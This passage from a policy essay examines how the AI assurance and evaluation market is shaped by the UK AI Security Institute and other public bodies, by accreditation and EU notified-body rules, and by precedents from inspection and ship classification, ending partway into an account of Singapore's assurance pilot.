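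Suppose a private evaluator offers a $1.5 million cyber test that would save OpenAI $2 million by finding flaws before release. If AISI's free test finds three-quarters of those flaws, the private test would save OpenAI only another $500,000, so OpenAI won't buy it. The evaluator can avoid this by testing something that AISI doesn't.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the Israeli evaluator Irregular, reports tests on real software and hardware. The model completed 39% of the "Hard" challenges and none of the "Elite" ones. A model that breaks into Zero Energy every time has reached the top of AISI's scale, so Irregular's results add information about what it can't yet do. OpenAI probably paid for the tests. If so, AISI's free testing hasn't removed all demand for private testing of the same skills, though OpenAI might have bought more if AISI didn't exist.

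AISI's results can also bring in customers for application assurance. After the Zero Energy test, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their defences. AISI won't test every hospital's network, so a worried hospital will have to hire a security tester. AISI is likely to take business from the few firms that test frontier models and create it for ordinary security testers.

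### Contracts, grants and staff

When AISI buys from a firm, the firm gets income and a well-known customer it can cite. In 2023 AISI's predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, worked with METR (then called ARC Evals), Apollo Research and Faculty, among others. All three are among the six evaluators that OpenAI and Anthropic named in the autumn of 2026, if Faculty counts as part of Accenture. The early work probably helped them, though the Taskforce may have picked organisations that would have done well anyway. British public money doesn't necessarily build a British industry, since METR and SpecterOps are both American.

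AISI also funds outside research, with more than £15 million in grants. Its Challenge Fund, which began in March 2025, supports research on testing how well AI systems resist misuse, according to techUK (2025). Grants can pay for new methods that no single client would finance because competitors would copy them. But grants replace private spending if firms would have developed the methods anyway, and a small firm can get better at writing applications than at finding customers. AISI wants its grants to speed up research globally, so a foreign proposal can beat a British one.

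AISI also competes with firms for staff. Most of its offers are between £65,000 and £145,000, according to an AISI advertisement reposted by Jobs Radar, and it adds a pension contribution of nearly 29% of base salary. British assurance generates only about £81,000 of gross value added per job, so many firms couldn't match even the middle of AISI's range. Much of the assurance industry pays less than AISI does, although Cavanaugh and Camilleri praise AISI for attracting top people despite paying less than the private sector. Their pay comparison does hold for frontier labs.

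The firms may get some of these people back, with better skills. AISI doesn't seem to publish figures on where its staff go, so the fractions in this example are invented. If a fifth of its 100 technical staff left each year and half of them joined British assurance firms, the firms would gain ten experienced people a year, enough for one or two teams like Apollo's at OpenAI. Some senior people have left AISI. It lists Geoffrey Irving as its former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as its former research director. J.J. Allaire, the American software developer who started the Inspect framework at AISI, now leads a nonprofit called Meridian Labs.

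AISI can hire technical staff of almost any nationality and sponsor their visas. Security clearance usually requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and a foreign engineer can build up that time in an AISI role that doesn't need clearance. A small firm that later wants to bid for sensitive government work would struggle to pay an engineer's salary during that wait.

### Inspect

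Inspect is a free, open-source framework for writing and running tests of AI systems, which AISI released in 2024. The evaluator supplies a dataset of questions, a "solver" that determines how to put each question to the model and which tools it may use, and a "scorer" that marks the answers. In a test of the Dublin company's triage assistant, the dataset would contain the 2,000 patient cases, the solver would submit them one at a time, and the scorer would compare each rating with the doctors'. When the US lab updates its model, the evaluator can rerun the test by changing a setting. The evaluator can also send the files to a second laboratory that wants to check the result.

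Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several national institutes and independent evaluators already use Inspect, including some in the US. METR moved its main measurements from its in-house software to Inspect, and Anthropic built its automated auditing tool, Petri, on Inspect.

If a new evaluation firm would otherwise need two engineers for a year to write such a framework, Inspect saves it about $928,000 at the rate in the example contract. This is nearly four times the profit on that contract, so free software could determine whether a firm gets started. Companies that sell testing software are worse off, since they now have to offer something Inspect lacks.

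Cavanaugh and Camilleri want Inspect to become the industry standard. They think this would give British firms a distinct advantage, because those firms could recruit people trained on it and work with its developers. The advantage is probably small. A firm in Toronto can download the same software, and trained staff become easier to find outside Britain as more people use it. Inspect may increase the world's supply of evaluation more than it increases Britain's share.

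### The Centre for AI Measurement

AISI influences private firms' methods through its publications as well as its software. In October 2026 it published technical guidance on gaps in how developers train and evaluate frontier models (Daws (2026), *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*). On the same day the AI minister promised AISI "a significant role" in shaping technical standards (Narayan (2026), *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). An agreed method helps the market grow because buyers can ask for it by name and compare quotes. But it hurts firms that charge extra for their own methods, and a poor method can be hard to get rid of once contracts refer to it.

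Britain now has a second public body working on methods. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the national measurement institute, has set up a Centre for AI Measurement. Crick (2026) explains in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK* that the centre will concentrate on the technical side of assurance, meaning methods, measures, tools and testing infrastructure. In September 2026 it asked assurance firms, developers, buyers and regulators which problems it should tackle first. Its exact measurement work is therefore still fairly open, but NPL's strengths are in data quality, uncertainty and traceability.

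Uncertainty matters because a test result depends partly on luck. Suppose 400 of the 2,000 patient cases are urgent and the triage assistant rates 12 of the urgent ones as routine. Its miss rate is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.7% to 5.2%. A competitor that misses 16 urgent cases, or 4%, may be just as good. A hospital that sees only "3%" and "4%" on two certificates could easily choose the worse product.

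Results also depend on test conditions. Crick notes that the same system may perform differently with other data, other workflows or less human supervision. AISI warned in July that low-budget tests can understate what a model can do, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A private evaluator working for a fixed fee earns more by stopping early, so a certificate should state how much computing power the evaluator used.

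The difficulty labels in Irregular's results are also a weak guide for buyers. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the Hard challenges but only 30% of the Medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard than on Medium too. This may be chance, or tasks that look harder to people may not be harder for models.

Traceability means that a chain of comparisons links a measurement to a common reference, with a known uncertainty at each step. An inspector checks a shop's scales with a weight that a laboratory has compared with a better weight, and so on up to the national standard at NPL. AI testing has no equivalent. The centre could create something similar by building triage assistants with known miss rates and sending them to private laboratories. If ten laboratories tested an assistant known to miss 3% of urgent cases and reported rates from 1% to 6%, the rates hospitals see on certificates would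 depend as much on the laboratory as on the product.

A laboratory that did well in such a comparison could show its score to a hospital in Canada that had never heard of it. This would help buyers tell strict certificates from lax ones, and it would take little business from private firms. NPL already works this way with private calibration laboratories. It calibrates their reference instruments, and they sell calibration to thousands of customers.

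### Institutes in other countries

The American counterpart of AISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST is the US equivalent of NPL, so the US houses frontier testing and measurement science in one organisation. CAISI signs voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, tests models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and publishes guidance on testing. It has had much less money than AISI. Congress allowed it up to $10 million in 2024, compared with AISI's £66 million (nearly $90 million).

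CAISI also has to represent American interests against what the government considers burdensome foreign regulation. In 2025 it tested models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and found them less capable and less secure than American ones. The commerce secretary presented the results as proof of American dominance. A foreign buyer has reason to read the results with some suspicion, even if the tests were sound.

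Canada's institute, which opened in November 2024, is mainly a funder. The government gave it C$50 million over five years. That averages C$10 million a year, less than a tenth of AISI's annual budget. Much of its research goes through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, and the National Research Council. It also contributes to the Alignment Project, a research fund that AISI runs. The institute poses little threat to Canadian assurance firms because it isn't trying to do their work. But university grants don't bring those firms customers, and a small institute can't train many evaluators.

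Australia announced its institute in November 2025 and committed A$29.9 million to it. The MP Kate Chaney wants it to receive A$100 million a year so that it can join AISI as a world leader. In *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* (Pearls and Irritations), she argues that testing, validation and compliance work tends to cluster where institutions are strong and oversight is credible.

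London is some evidence for Chaney's view, but the US is a counterexample. Four of the six evaluators that OpenAI and Anthropic named in the autumn are American, although CAISI is much smaller than AISI. Being close to the labs and to rich donors seems to matter more than having a well-funded public institute. Australia has neither advantage, so a bigger institute would probably improve the government's own expertise, which Chaney also wants, more than it would increase exports of frontier testing.

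Institutes from Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the US and the EU formed an international network in November 2024. The network's most useful products so far are joint tests, in which several institutes test the same models and compare their methods. In one exercise, institutes tested two models in ten languages, including Telugu, Farsi and Kiswahili, and found that safeguards were often somewhat weaker outside English. In 2025 Singapore and Britain led tests of AI agents, which showed that results can change with technical settings such as how much text the agent may produce.

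These exercises give private laboratories better methods at no cost. They also suggest that small countries may be well placed to test AI in their own languages, since an evaluator in Nairobi can judge answers in Kiswahili better than one in San Francisco. The network has no system for its members to accept one another's results as certificates.

### Which tests the state should do itself

In 2024, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, in *Public vs Private Bodies*, studied nine inspection systems to work out who should test advanced AI. Their cases included the certification of aircraft, cyber security at nuclear plants, approval of radio devices and audits of company accounts. They then proposed deciding in three steps:

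1. Ask how critical the test is. Severe or poorly understood risks, hard-to-verify claims and sensitive information all favour a public body, or an auditor that a public body appoints.
2. Ask who can do the work efficiently. A large volume of tests that don't need secret information favours private firms.
3. Choose the kind of auditor that fits both answers.

By this logic, the state should take part directly in tests of the most dangerous capabilities, especially tests that need access to a model's internals. Under public supervision, private firms could check how a company is run, most of its security, and how its models perform on standard benchmarks.

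Stein and colleagues acknowledge a weak point in the argument. They describe how existing systems divide the work but don't measure which systems work best. Governments may inspect nuclear plants themselves for historical reasons, and a private inspector might do equally well. Practice at the labs also differs from the argument, since the evaluators embedded there are private organisations, even for work on models' internals.

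Stein and colleagues also found that public inspectors in several industries, including aviation and healthcare, first learned how to do the work, then wrote standard guidelines and gradually handed more of it to private auditors. A public institute that seems to compete with private firms may therefore be preparing a market for them. To do so, it must publish what it learns and give up the work, which an institute proud of its expertise may be reluctant to do.

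The logic is less encouraging for countries without frontier labs. If governments keep the most sensitive tests for public bodies, CAISI is the natural candidate to test American models, and London or Singapore would have to compete for the rest. Application assurance is a much safer market because the number of products is huge and most tests need no secrets. Stein and colleagues favour private firms under these conditions.

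### Should AISI build up British firms?

Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to "anchor" the British assurance industry. AISI would maintain Inspect and help the government decide what to require when buying assurance, especially for critical infrastructure that the government wants domestic firms to check. UKAS, the national accreditation service, would then approve firms that meet the requirements. Approved firms would gain the government as a regular customer and a mark of quality to show private customers. Britain's national security organisations still do most of their assurance themselves, so the government could move some of that work to these firms.

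In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also sees an opportunity for Britain to become a world leader in exporting AI assurance. But it stresses that AISI isn't a regulator and depends on developers' voluntary cooperation and on talented staff, and it wants the government to protect both.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching AISI's staff and say that it shouldn't, for example, fund research. AISI already funds research, so by their standard it may be overstretched. Stein and colleagues estimate that testing for a single threat can take up to a dozen people. If every threat needed that many, AISI's technical staff of about 100 could cover eight at once, provided they did nothing else.

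How much the new job would add to AISI's costs depends on how thoroughly AISI does it. Spending one month of a specialist's time each year on each of Britain's 84 specialised firms would take seven full-time people. If testing makes up half of the firms' £0.7 billion of sales, and repeating a test costs half as much as the original, repeating a fifth of the tests would cost about £35 million a year, more than half of AISI's regular budget. AISI could afford to write requirements, but it would need much more money to check whether firms meet them.

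A second objection is that AISI would be both testing AI and promoting an industry that tests AI. If it helped a British firm win government contracts, and the firm then approved a model in which AISI found a dangerous flaw, publishing the finding would protect the public but embarrass the firm. The US Federal Aviation Administration had a similar conflict. It was responsible for both promoting air travel and keeping it safe until 1996, when Congress removed its duty to promote air travel after a ValuJet crash killed 110 people.

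The comparison is a little unfair to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, because AISI would be promoting assurance firms, which are like the inspectors rather than the airlines, and good inspectors make flying safer. Their plan also leaves UKAS to approve the firms. But assurance firms can be careless, and AISI is the public body best able to notice. If its success depended on how much British firms sold, it would have a reason to ignore careless work.

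The government could keep most of the benefits by splitting the work. AISI could write the technical requirements, maintain Inspect and check a sample of firms' results, while UKAS accredits the firms, departments choose their own suppliers and the trade ministry promotes the firms' services abroad. AISI's budget and its managers' pay should depend on how many faults it finds, including faults in British firms' work, and never on export figures.

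## How a certificate issued in one country is accepted in another

UKAS can approve a British assurance firm, but the firm won't export much if customers abroad don't trust its certificates. Suppose that a hospital in Singapore is thinking of buying the Dublin company's triage assistant. A London certifier has certified the company against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, but the hospital has never heard of this certifier. It can still rely on the certificate because of a chain of checks:

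- The certifier audited the Dublin company.
- UKAS examined the certifier.
- Accreditation bodies from other countries examined UKAS.
- Singapore's accreditation council belongs to the same international arrangement as UKAS, and members accept one another's accreditations.

Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated has run this arrangement since 1 January 2026. It took over from the International Accreditation Forum, which dealt mainly with certifiers, and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC). It had 159 members by October 2025, according to ILAC's *A short History of the Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*. The Singapore Accreditation Council (SAC) is a full member.

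The British part of the chain is new. UKAS accredited its first certifier for ISO/IEC 42001, BSI, only in November 2025, and has since accredited LRQA and ISOQAR. It has finished its pilot and now takes applications through its normal process.

### What the certificate attests

The certificate shows that the Dublin company manages its AI in an orderly way. UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)* lists leadership, risk management, operational controls, performance evaluation and continual improvement among the areas the standard covers. The standard doesn't set a maximum rate of missed heart attacks. Suppose the Dublin company decides that its assistant may miss up to 5% of urgent cases, measures a miss rate of 3% and keeps good records. A rival sets its limit at 1% and measures 0.5%. Both can hold the same certificate, and nobody in the chain has to test either assistant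 by entering symptoms.

The certificate is even weaker evidence that a frontier model is safe. Anthropic obtained one in January 2025, long before it built the models that METR examined in the autumn of 2026. Certifiers' advertising can obscure this limit. BSI (2026) tells customers that accredited certification lets them demonstrate that their AI systems are "developed, deployed, and managed ethically", which a hospital could easily read as a verdict on the product.

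### The standard for certifiers

Certifiers have to meet standards too. The general standard for certifiers of management systems, ISO/IEC 17021-1, applies to auditors of everything from food safety to office security, so UKAS can't use it to check whether an auditor understands training data. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements specific to AI. Certifiers use it when they audit AI management systems, and accreditation bodies use it when they assess those certifiers (ISO, 2025).

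The new standard covers conflicts of interest, auditors' technical competence, outside experts, remote audits and the checks that follow certification. Its mandatory annex on audit time may matter most commercially. A certifier that charges by the day can undercut its rivals by sending an auditor for two days instead of five. Gujarat's underpaid pollution auditors show the danger of such price-cutting, which a common method of calculating audit time makes harder.

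### Where recognition stops

The arrangement commits accreditation bodies to accept one another's work, but it doesn't oblige a hospital to buy a product because it has a certificate, or a government to treat the certificate as proof of compliance with its laws. UKAS's description of the principle as "accredited once, accepted everywhere" is therefore too optimistic.

BSI's multiple accreditations suggest that approval from one country's accreditation body doesn't satisfy customers everywhere. By March 2026 BSI had obtained accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 from UKAS in Britain and from Dutch and American bodies, and it presented the American one as a way to give the US market confidence. Part of the reason may be that large certifiers often work through separate national companies.

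The EU has a much firmer limit. Where its AI Act requires an outside assessment, normally only a notified body can do it. The European Commission's *Article 31* requires a notified body to be established under the law of an EU member state, carry liability insurance unless the state takes on the liability, and have enough technical, legal and scientific staff permanently available, so a company with only a mailing address in the EU wouldn't qualify.

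A notified body must also avoid consultancy that could compromise its judgement. A small firm whose main business is helping companies prepare their own assessments may therefore have to choose between that work and becoming a notified body.

A firm that meets the conditions applies to the authority of the state where it is established. If the authority approves, it notifies the European Commission and the other member states, and the firm can then work across the EU as a notified body. DEKRA, a German inspection company, says it is the first laboratory accredited for biometric AI under the AI Act. The accreditation, which came from the Dutch accreditation council, brings DEKRA closer to becoming a notified body for AI, but DEKRA still needs the notification.

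Accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 helps little here. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) explain in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that European accreditation bodies prefer ISO/IEC 17065, a standard for product certifiers, for the Act's own assessment procedure. It fits better because the assessor has to examine the technical documentation as well as the management system. BSI's three accreditations for AI management systems therefore don't qualify it to approve face recognition.

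EU states had probably not designated any bodies under the AI Act by December 2026. Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, said designation could begin only after the EU and national governments had adopted further rules, perhaps in early 2027. The requirements apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028, so states would have about eighteen months to designate assessors, who would also have to finish their work in that period. Team-NB expects bottlenecks. Its members would benefit from easier rules, but the timetable does look tight.

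Existing notified bodies have an advantage over start-ups. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a body that already assesses medical devices can also assess the AI in them if its authority has checked certain requirements on independence and competence. It must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. A start-up has no such interim right. About fifty notified bodies work under the EU's main medical device law, and the Dublin company will most likely go to one of them.

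Under the same regulation, notified bodies assess some of the largest AI companies' own products. If a company builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model and the system needs an outside assessment, the Commission is responsible for the assessment but must entrust the work to a notified body, which the company pays directly. A London firm couldn't do this assessment from London, even if it had tested the underlying model for years.

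### Getting into the EU from London, Zurich or Singapore

British organisations lost their status as EU notified bodies when the Brexit transition ended, and the trade agreement that followed does not provide for general mutual recognition of conformity assessment. BSI had prepared by moving its European certificates to a Dutch subsidiary. A London AI assessor could do the same, but it would have to employ people in the EU, so some of the wages Britain hoped to earn would go to workers there.

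A treaty could remove the need for a subsidiary, but the assessor's country would first have to negotiate one with the EU. The European Commission's *Article 39* allows assessors from outside the EU to do a notified body's work if their country has such an agreement and the assessors meet equivalent requirements. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 39* notes that the Act's preamble also supports mutual recognition of results wherever the assessor is located.

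Such agreements can be fragile. Switzerland has had one with the EU since 2002 that covers many kinds of product. In 2021, during a wider dispute about relations with Switzerland, the EU declined to update the part on medical devices. Swiss assessors could then no longer certify new devices for the EU market, regardless of the quality of their work. Singapore is in a weaker position than Switzerland because it has no broad agreement of this kind with the EU.

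Norway has an easier route to EU acceptance of its certificates because it belongs to the European Economic Area (EEA), which adopts most EU product law. The Future of Life Institute reported in June 2026 that the AI Act was still under scrutiny for inclusion in EEA law. Once the Act is included, a Norwegian assessor should be able to compete on the same terms as a German one.

Firms in other countries can work as subcontractors. A notified body may use outside testers if it has enough expertise to judge their work and takes responsibility for it. Suppose a German notified body charges €100,000 to assess a triage assistant for use in several languages and pays a Singapore laboratory €40,000 to run the tests. The laboratory earns export income without a European licence, but the German body keeps the client and issues the certificate.

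California's law on independent verification organisations is more open to foreign firms, but a British firm can't know whether accreditation from UKAS will help it qualify there until the state publishes its criteria.

### How inspection became a world business

Several European countries have built large businesses on inspecting other people's goods. The figures below are approximate and refer to 2024.

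| Group | Home | Original business | Revenue | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGS | Switzerland | Grain inspection, 1878 | €7.1 billion (CHF 6.8 billion) | 99,500 |
| Bureau Veritas | France | Information on ships for insurers, 1828 | €6.2 billion | 84,000 |
| TÜV SÜD | Germany | Boiler inspection, 1866 | €3.4 billion | 30,000 |
| DNV | Norway | Ship inspection for insurers, 1864 | €3 billion | 15,000 |

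The inspection company SGS is the most encouraging precedent for a country like Singapore, because it shows that a country can host a leading inspector without having the industry it inspects. SGS began in the French port of Rouen, where it checked grain cargoes so that buyers and sellers didn't have to trust each other's scales. It moved to Geneva in 1915 because Switzerland was neutral in the First World War. Switzerland had no seaport and exported little grain.

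However, SGS had already learned the inspection business in France. It also had to send people wherever the grain was, and nearly all its staff now work outside Switzerland. Switzerland gets headquarters jobs and tax revenue, but most of the inspectors' wages go to other countries.

The other three grew out of industries at home or nearby. Bureau Veritas started in Antwerp, a busy port, and soon moved to Paris. Norwegian insurance clubs founded DNV to have a common set of rules for judging ships, when Norway had one of the world's largest merchant fleets.

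The German TÜV companies began as boiler inspection associations. After a boiler exploded at a Mannheim brewery in 1865, local factory owners founded an association to inspect their own boilers, and owners elsewhere copied them. Prussia later excused members of such associations from government inspection. The associations then took on other inspections required by law, including regular car inspections. This work gave TÜV SÜD, the largest of their successors, decades of guaranteed income at home before it became a global business.

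### Ship classification

Ship classification is the closest precedent for AI assurance. A classification society is a private body that sets technical rules for ships and checks whether each ship meets them. The shipowner pays, but insurers, cargo owners and crews rely on the result and usually can't inspect the ship themselves.

Insurers created the first demand for ship grading. In 1760, customers of a London coffee house founded the society that became Lloyd's Register, and in 1764 it published a book that graded ships' hulls and equipment. Insurers subscribed to the book, so the people who paid for the grades were those who would lose money if the grades were wrong. Shipowners disliked some of the grades and started a rival book in 1799. Competition nearly ruined both, and they merged in 1834 under a committee of insurers, merchants and shipowners. Shipowners' survey fees became the main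 source of income, which created the same conflict of interest that AI evaluators have today.

Flag states, the countries where ships are registered, require much of the work that classification societies do. International treaties require these states to certify that their ships are safe. Few have surveyors in ports around the world, so most delegate the work to classification societies. Treaty rules also require ships to meet the structural standards of a society that the flag state recognises, or equivalent national standards.

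Shipowners contributed the fees, and some of them also wanted leniency. An owner gains from a lax society if

repairs avoided > extra insurance + lost business + expected cost of being held in port

In an invented example, a strict classification society requires €100,000 more maintenance each year on a new tanker than a lax one does. Moving to the lax society would cost the owner €400,000 a year in higher premiums and lost customers, so the owner stays with the strict one. For a thirty-year-old coastal freighter, the strict society requires €300,000 of steel repairs. A lax certificate costs that ship's owner only €50,000, because the ship carries cheap cargo and its customers ask few questions, so the owner chooses the lax society. Both societies can therefore stay in business, with the strict one certifying good ships and the lax one certifying bad ones.

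Flag states helped lax classification societies survive. A country that earns fees from registering ships has little reason to turn away an owner over which society they use, and some flag states recognised societies that stricter states wouldn't. Owners could also leave a society that demanded expensive repairs and join another, a practice known as class hopping.

Other institutions have limited the damage. The leading classification societies formed an association, IACS, in 1968, and its members now class more than 90% of the world's cargo tonnage. In the 1990s they tightened their rules on transfers so that an owner can't escape overdue repairs by switching to another member. Many insurers and banks require ships to be classed by an IACS member. Port inspectors in Europe can hold unsafe ships even if their certificates are in order, and they publish how each society's ships perform in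 inspections.

Membership of the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS) does not guarantee that a society's certificates are reliable. The tanker Erika broke up off Brittany in December 1999 and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of oil. The Italian society RINA had taken over the ship's classification from Bureau Veritas the year before, and both were members of IACS. The EU responded by supervising classification societies more closely, and it now inspects them regularly and can fine them.

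AI assurance has no equivalent of the port inspectors yet. A health regulator could do similar work by testing triage assistants in use and publishing how often the products certified by each assessor failed. Buyers would then have a reason to prefer strict assessors, even at a higher price.

### What AI assurance has and lacks

Having the industry at home helped most of these inspectors learn. Britain has some of this advantage in frontier AI because Google DeepMind is in London, but Singapore and Switzerland would have to learn more from labs abroad. Application assurance requires less learning abroad, because every rich country has hospitals and banks that use AI. A Singaporean laboratory, for example, can study how nurses use triage assistants in local hospitals.

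Inspectors in older industries also had methods that lasted. A boiler inspector can fill a boiler with water, raise the pressure above normal and look for leaks, and the same test works on next year's boiler. Evaluators of frontier AI may have to rebuild their tests within months. The UK government warns that certifying assurance processes too early could suggest a consensus that doesn't exist and make the processes harder to update. It also cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.

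ISO/IEC 42001 avoids this problem because a certifier can use the same standard after a model changes. Accredited test reports would be more useful to the hospital, and the international arrangement already covers laboratories. But there is no agreed test for triage assistants that a laboratory in one country could run and a laboratory in another could repeat.

Requirements to buy AI assurance are arriving slowly, and mostly in places that have their own assessors. Norway's insurers could create DNV for themselves, and Prussia could give work to German boiler inspectors. Britain can likewise require its own hospitals to buy assurance, but it can't make the EU accept a British assessor.

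Physical presence mattered for ships and grain because somebody had to climb into the hull or take a sample. A classification society with surveyors in hundreds of ports could survey an owner's ship in any of them, and a newcomer couldn't build such a network quickly. An AI assessor can test many products over the internet, although embedded evaluation at a frontier lab is an exception. Remote testing makes it easier for a Singapore firm to serve foreign clients while keeping the wages in Singapore, but it also makes it easier for a firm in Bangalore or Virginia to take those clients.

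Liability did less to build the older ship classification industry than one might expect. Spain sued the American Bureau of Shipping for about $1 billion after the tanker Prestige sank in 2002, and lost in the American courts ten years later. French courts convicted RINA over the Erika oil spill, but a classification society rarely pays anything close to the cost of a disaster. These low payouts probably helped the industry survive, since its fees are tiny compared with the value of a ship and the damage it can do, but they also left the societies with less to lose from a careless survey. The European court cases over PIP's breast implants show that courts can struggle to decide how much a certifier should have checked.

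AI assessors will want similar protection, and small ones may need it. A government could cap their liability for honest mistakes but remove the cap for those that skipped required tests. Insurers could then price the remaining risk, and assessors would still have a reason to be careful.

### Old inspectors or new firms?

Established certifiers are already winning the work that depends on accreditation. In 2025 UKAS named the first seven organisations nearing accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001: BSI, Intertek, LRQA, ISOQAR, NQA, Schellman and TÜV UK. None is an AI start-up, and LRQA used to be part of Lloyd's Register. The business was also international from the start. TÜV UK belongs to a German group, Schellman is American, and UKAS was observing certifiers at work in the US, China and India.

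These firms already know how to pass an accreditation assessment, and many have thousands of clients who buy other certificates. If a manufacturer pays BSI to audit its information security, BSI can offer an AI audit during the same visit. A new firm first has to find clients, prove its competence and wait for accreditation. The EU's interim rules for existing notified bodies add to the established firms' advantage.

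In frontier testing, none of the six evaluators that OpenAI and Anthropic named in the autumn of 2026 came from the inspection industry. Inspection groups would struggle to hire the same people under their usual business model. Revenue per employee is about €71,000 at SGS and €200,000 at DNV, while AVERI, the auditing think tank, budgets about €400,000 per person. An inspection group could pay a small AI team far more than its other staff, but it would need clients willing to pay much more than they do for an ordinary audit.

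Inspection groups can also buy the expertise. They have grown for decades by acquiring laboratories and specialist firms, and DNV has invested in a fund that backs AI assurance companies. A start-up with good tests for medical AI may therefore become a department or subcontractor of an older company. This could work well for the customer, because the start-up knows how to test the assistant and the older company has the accreditation.

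Britain, France, Germany, Norway and Switzerland have an advantage here because they host the headquarters of large inspection groups. Singapore's position is weaker because TÜV SÜD bought its national testing business, PSB, in 2006. The laboratories still employ people in Singapore, but the parent company in Munich can decide where to build its AI business.

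## What the UK, Singapore and other countries have tried

The British and Singaporean governments have both set out to build an AI assurance industry. Britain is trying to improve assurance providers, while Singapore finds companies that already use AI and introduces them to firms that can test it. These programmes, and smaller efforts elsewhere, can be compared by what they help to sell, who is meant to buy it, how much public money they use and what they have achieved.

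### Britain starts with the profession

In its September 2025 roadmap, the UK government names four barriers to the growth of third-party assurance.

| Barrier | Problem | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Buyers can't tell good assurance from bad | A future profession, beginning with a voluntary code of ethics |
| Skills | Firms struggle to find people who know both AI and law or governance | A framework of the skills that each role needs |
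| Information access | Clients withhold information, or don't know what to hand over | A map of what each service needs, followed by guidelines |
| Innovation | Firms have little incentive to pay for new methods | An £11 million fund |

Neither a shortage of customers nor recognition abroad is on the list.

The work on information access addresses a practical problem. If an auditor asks the Dublin company for everything it has on the triage assistant, the company may refuse, or it may hand over patient records that the auditor doesn't need. An agreed list of what to provide for each type of audit would help both sides. The list could include training data, the model's parameters, records of updates and documents on who is responsible for what.

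The government considered three ways to raise quality: certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying the methods that firms use, or accrediting the firms themselves. It chose to begin with individuals because it thought the market too young for the other two. Assurance services vary widely and are often custom-made, so one set of requirements would be unlikely to fit them all, and accreditors have few standards to check them against.

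This choice puts exporters at a disadvantage. The government expects certifying methods and accrediting firms to make it easier to enter foreign markets, because both rest on international standards. It claims no such benefit for registering professionals, and a hospital in Singapore may never have heard of a British register of AI auditors.

Good training doesn't make a firm honest. Arthur Andersen's auditors were qualified accountants, yet the firm approved Enron's misleading accounts. A professional register can help if auditors can be struck off it, because an auditor who is caught could lose a career, whereas the firm might lose only a client. Britain will start with a voluntary code of ethics, under which no one can be struck off.

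The case for the skills framework is stronger. Research by the government and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, found that firms train their auditors in-house because outside courses are expensive and often of little practical use. Aspiring AI auditors have no clear route into the job. If employers agree on what an auditor should know, universities can design courses around it.

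### The consortium, the fund and a new government

The AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, which is supposed to build the profession, began work in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. BCS, the chartered institute for IT, chairs it, and techUK leads its industry advisory group. In its first year it has to write the code of ethics, the skills framework and the map of information requirements. A certificate for professionals, probably starting with auditors, would follow, so nobody is likely to hold one before the second half of 2027. Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026) gives the consortium's aims as trust in AI and economic growth through responsible adoption, both of which concern the home market.

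Both organisations have something at stake. BCS sells professional certificates and had already called for the registration of AI assurance professionals. techUK's members include companies that build and buy AI, so the companies under audit will help decide what auditors may ask to see. Leaving them out would be foolish, because they know which records exist and what it costs to produce them, but they also have a reason to limit what auditors can request.

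The £11 million fund is meant to pay for research, pilot projects and prototypes, and the government planned to open it to applications in spring 2026. The OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policies, listed it as active on 28 July but mentioned no awards. Divided equally among Britain's 84 specialised firms, the fund would provide about £131,000 each, less than half of what AVERI budgets for one person for a year, though a few firms could get much more.

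The bigger problem is that the fund focuses on highly capable AI systems, while most of the specialists work on applications for banks and drug companies. An earlier government competition, the Fairness Innovation Challenge, was closer to their business. It gave just over £500,000 to four teams that developed ways to audit AI for bias in healthcare, recruitment, finance and universities, and anyone can now use the results.

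In July 2026 Britain's new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT, the department that had written the roadmap. The House of Lords promptly asked what would happen to AI funding and strategy (Saran, 2026, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*). The consortium was then six weeks old. Kanishka Narayan remained AI minister after the 20 July reshuffle, according to a photograph caption in *Government launches AI competition to help UK firms improve public services* (Woollacott, 2026).

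Most of the UK's assurance measures seem to have survived. The OECD still listed the fund as active a week after the reshuffle, the Centre for AI Measurement was asking firms for advice in September, and AISI was in line for more money in October. The consortium is probably harder to abolish than a department because a chartered body outside government chairs it. It is less clear who is now responsible for the ambition to lead the world in assurance. The summary of HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promises opportunities in every postcode, larger home-grown AI firms and protection from threats. Assurance could contribute to all of these, but the summary doesn't mention it.

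### Singapore starts with the customers

Singapore's nonprofit AI Verify Foundation and its parent, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025. IMDA is the state agency that promotes and regulates the digital industry. By May, the pilot had matched 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testers, according to the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*.

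The ground rules kept the pilot firmly within application assurance. Each product had to be in use or about to go live, the tester had to come from outside, and the test had to cover the whole application and not just the model inside it. Checks of a company's paperwork didn't count (AI Verify Foundation). These are some of the pairs:

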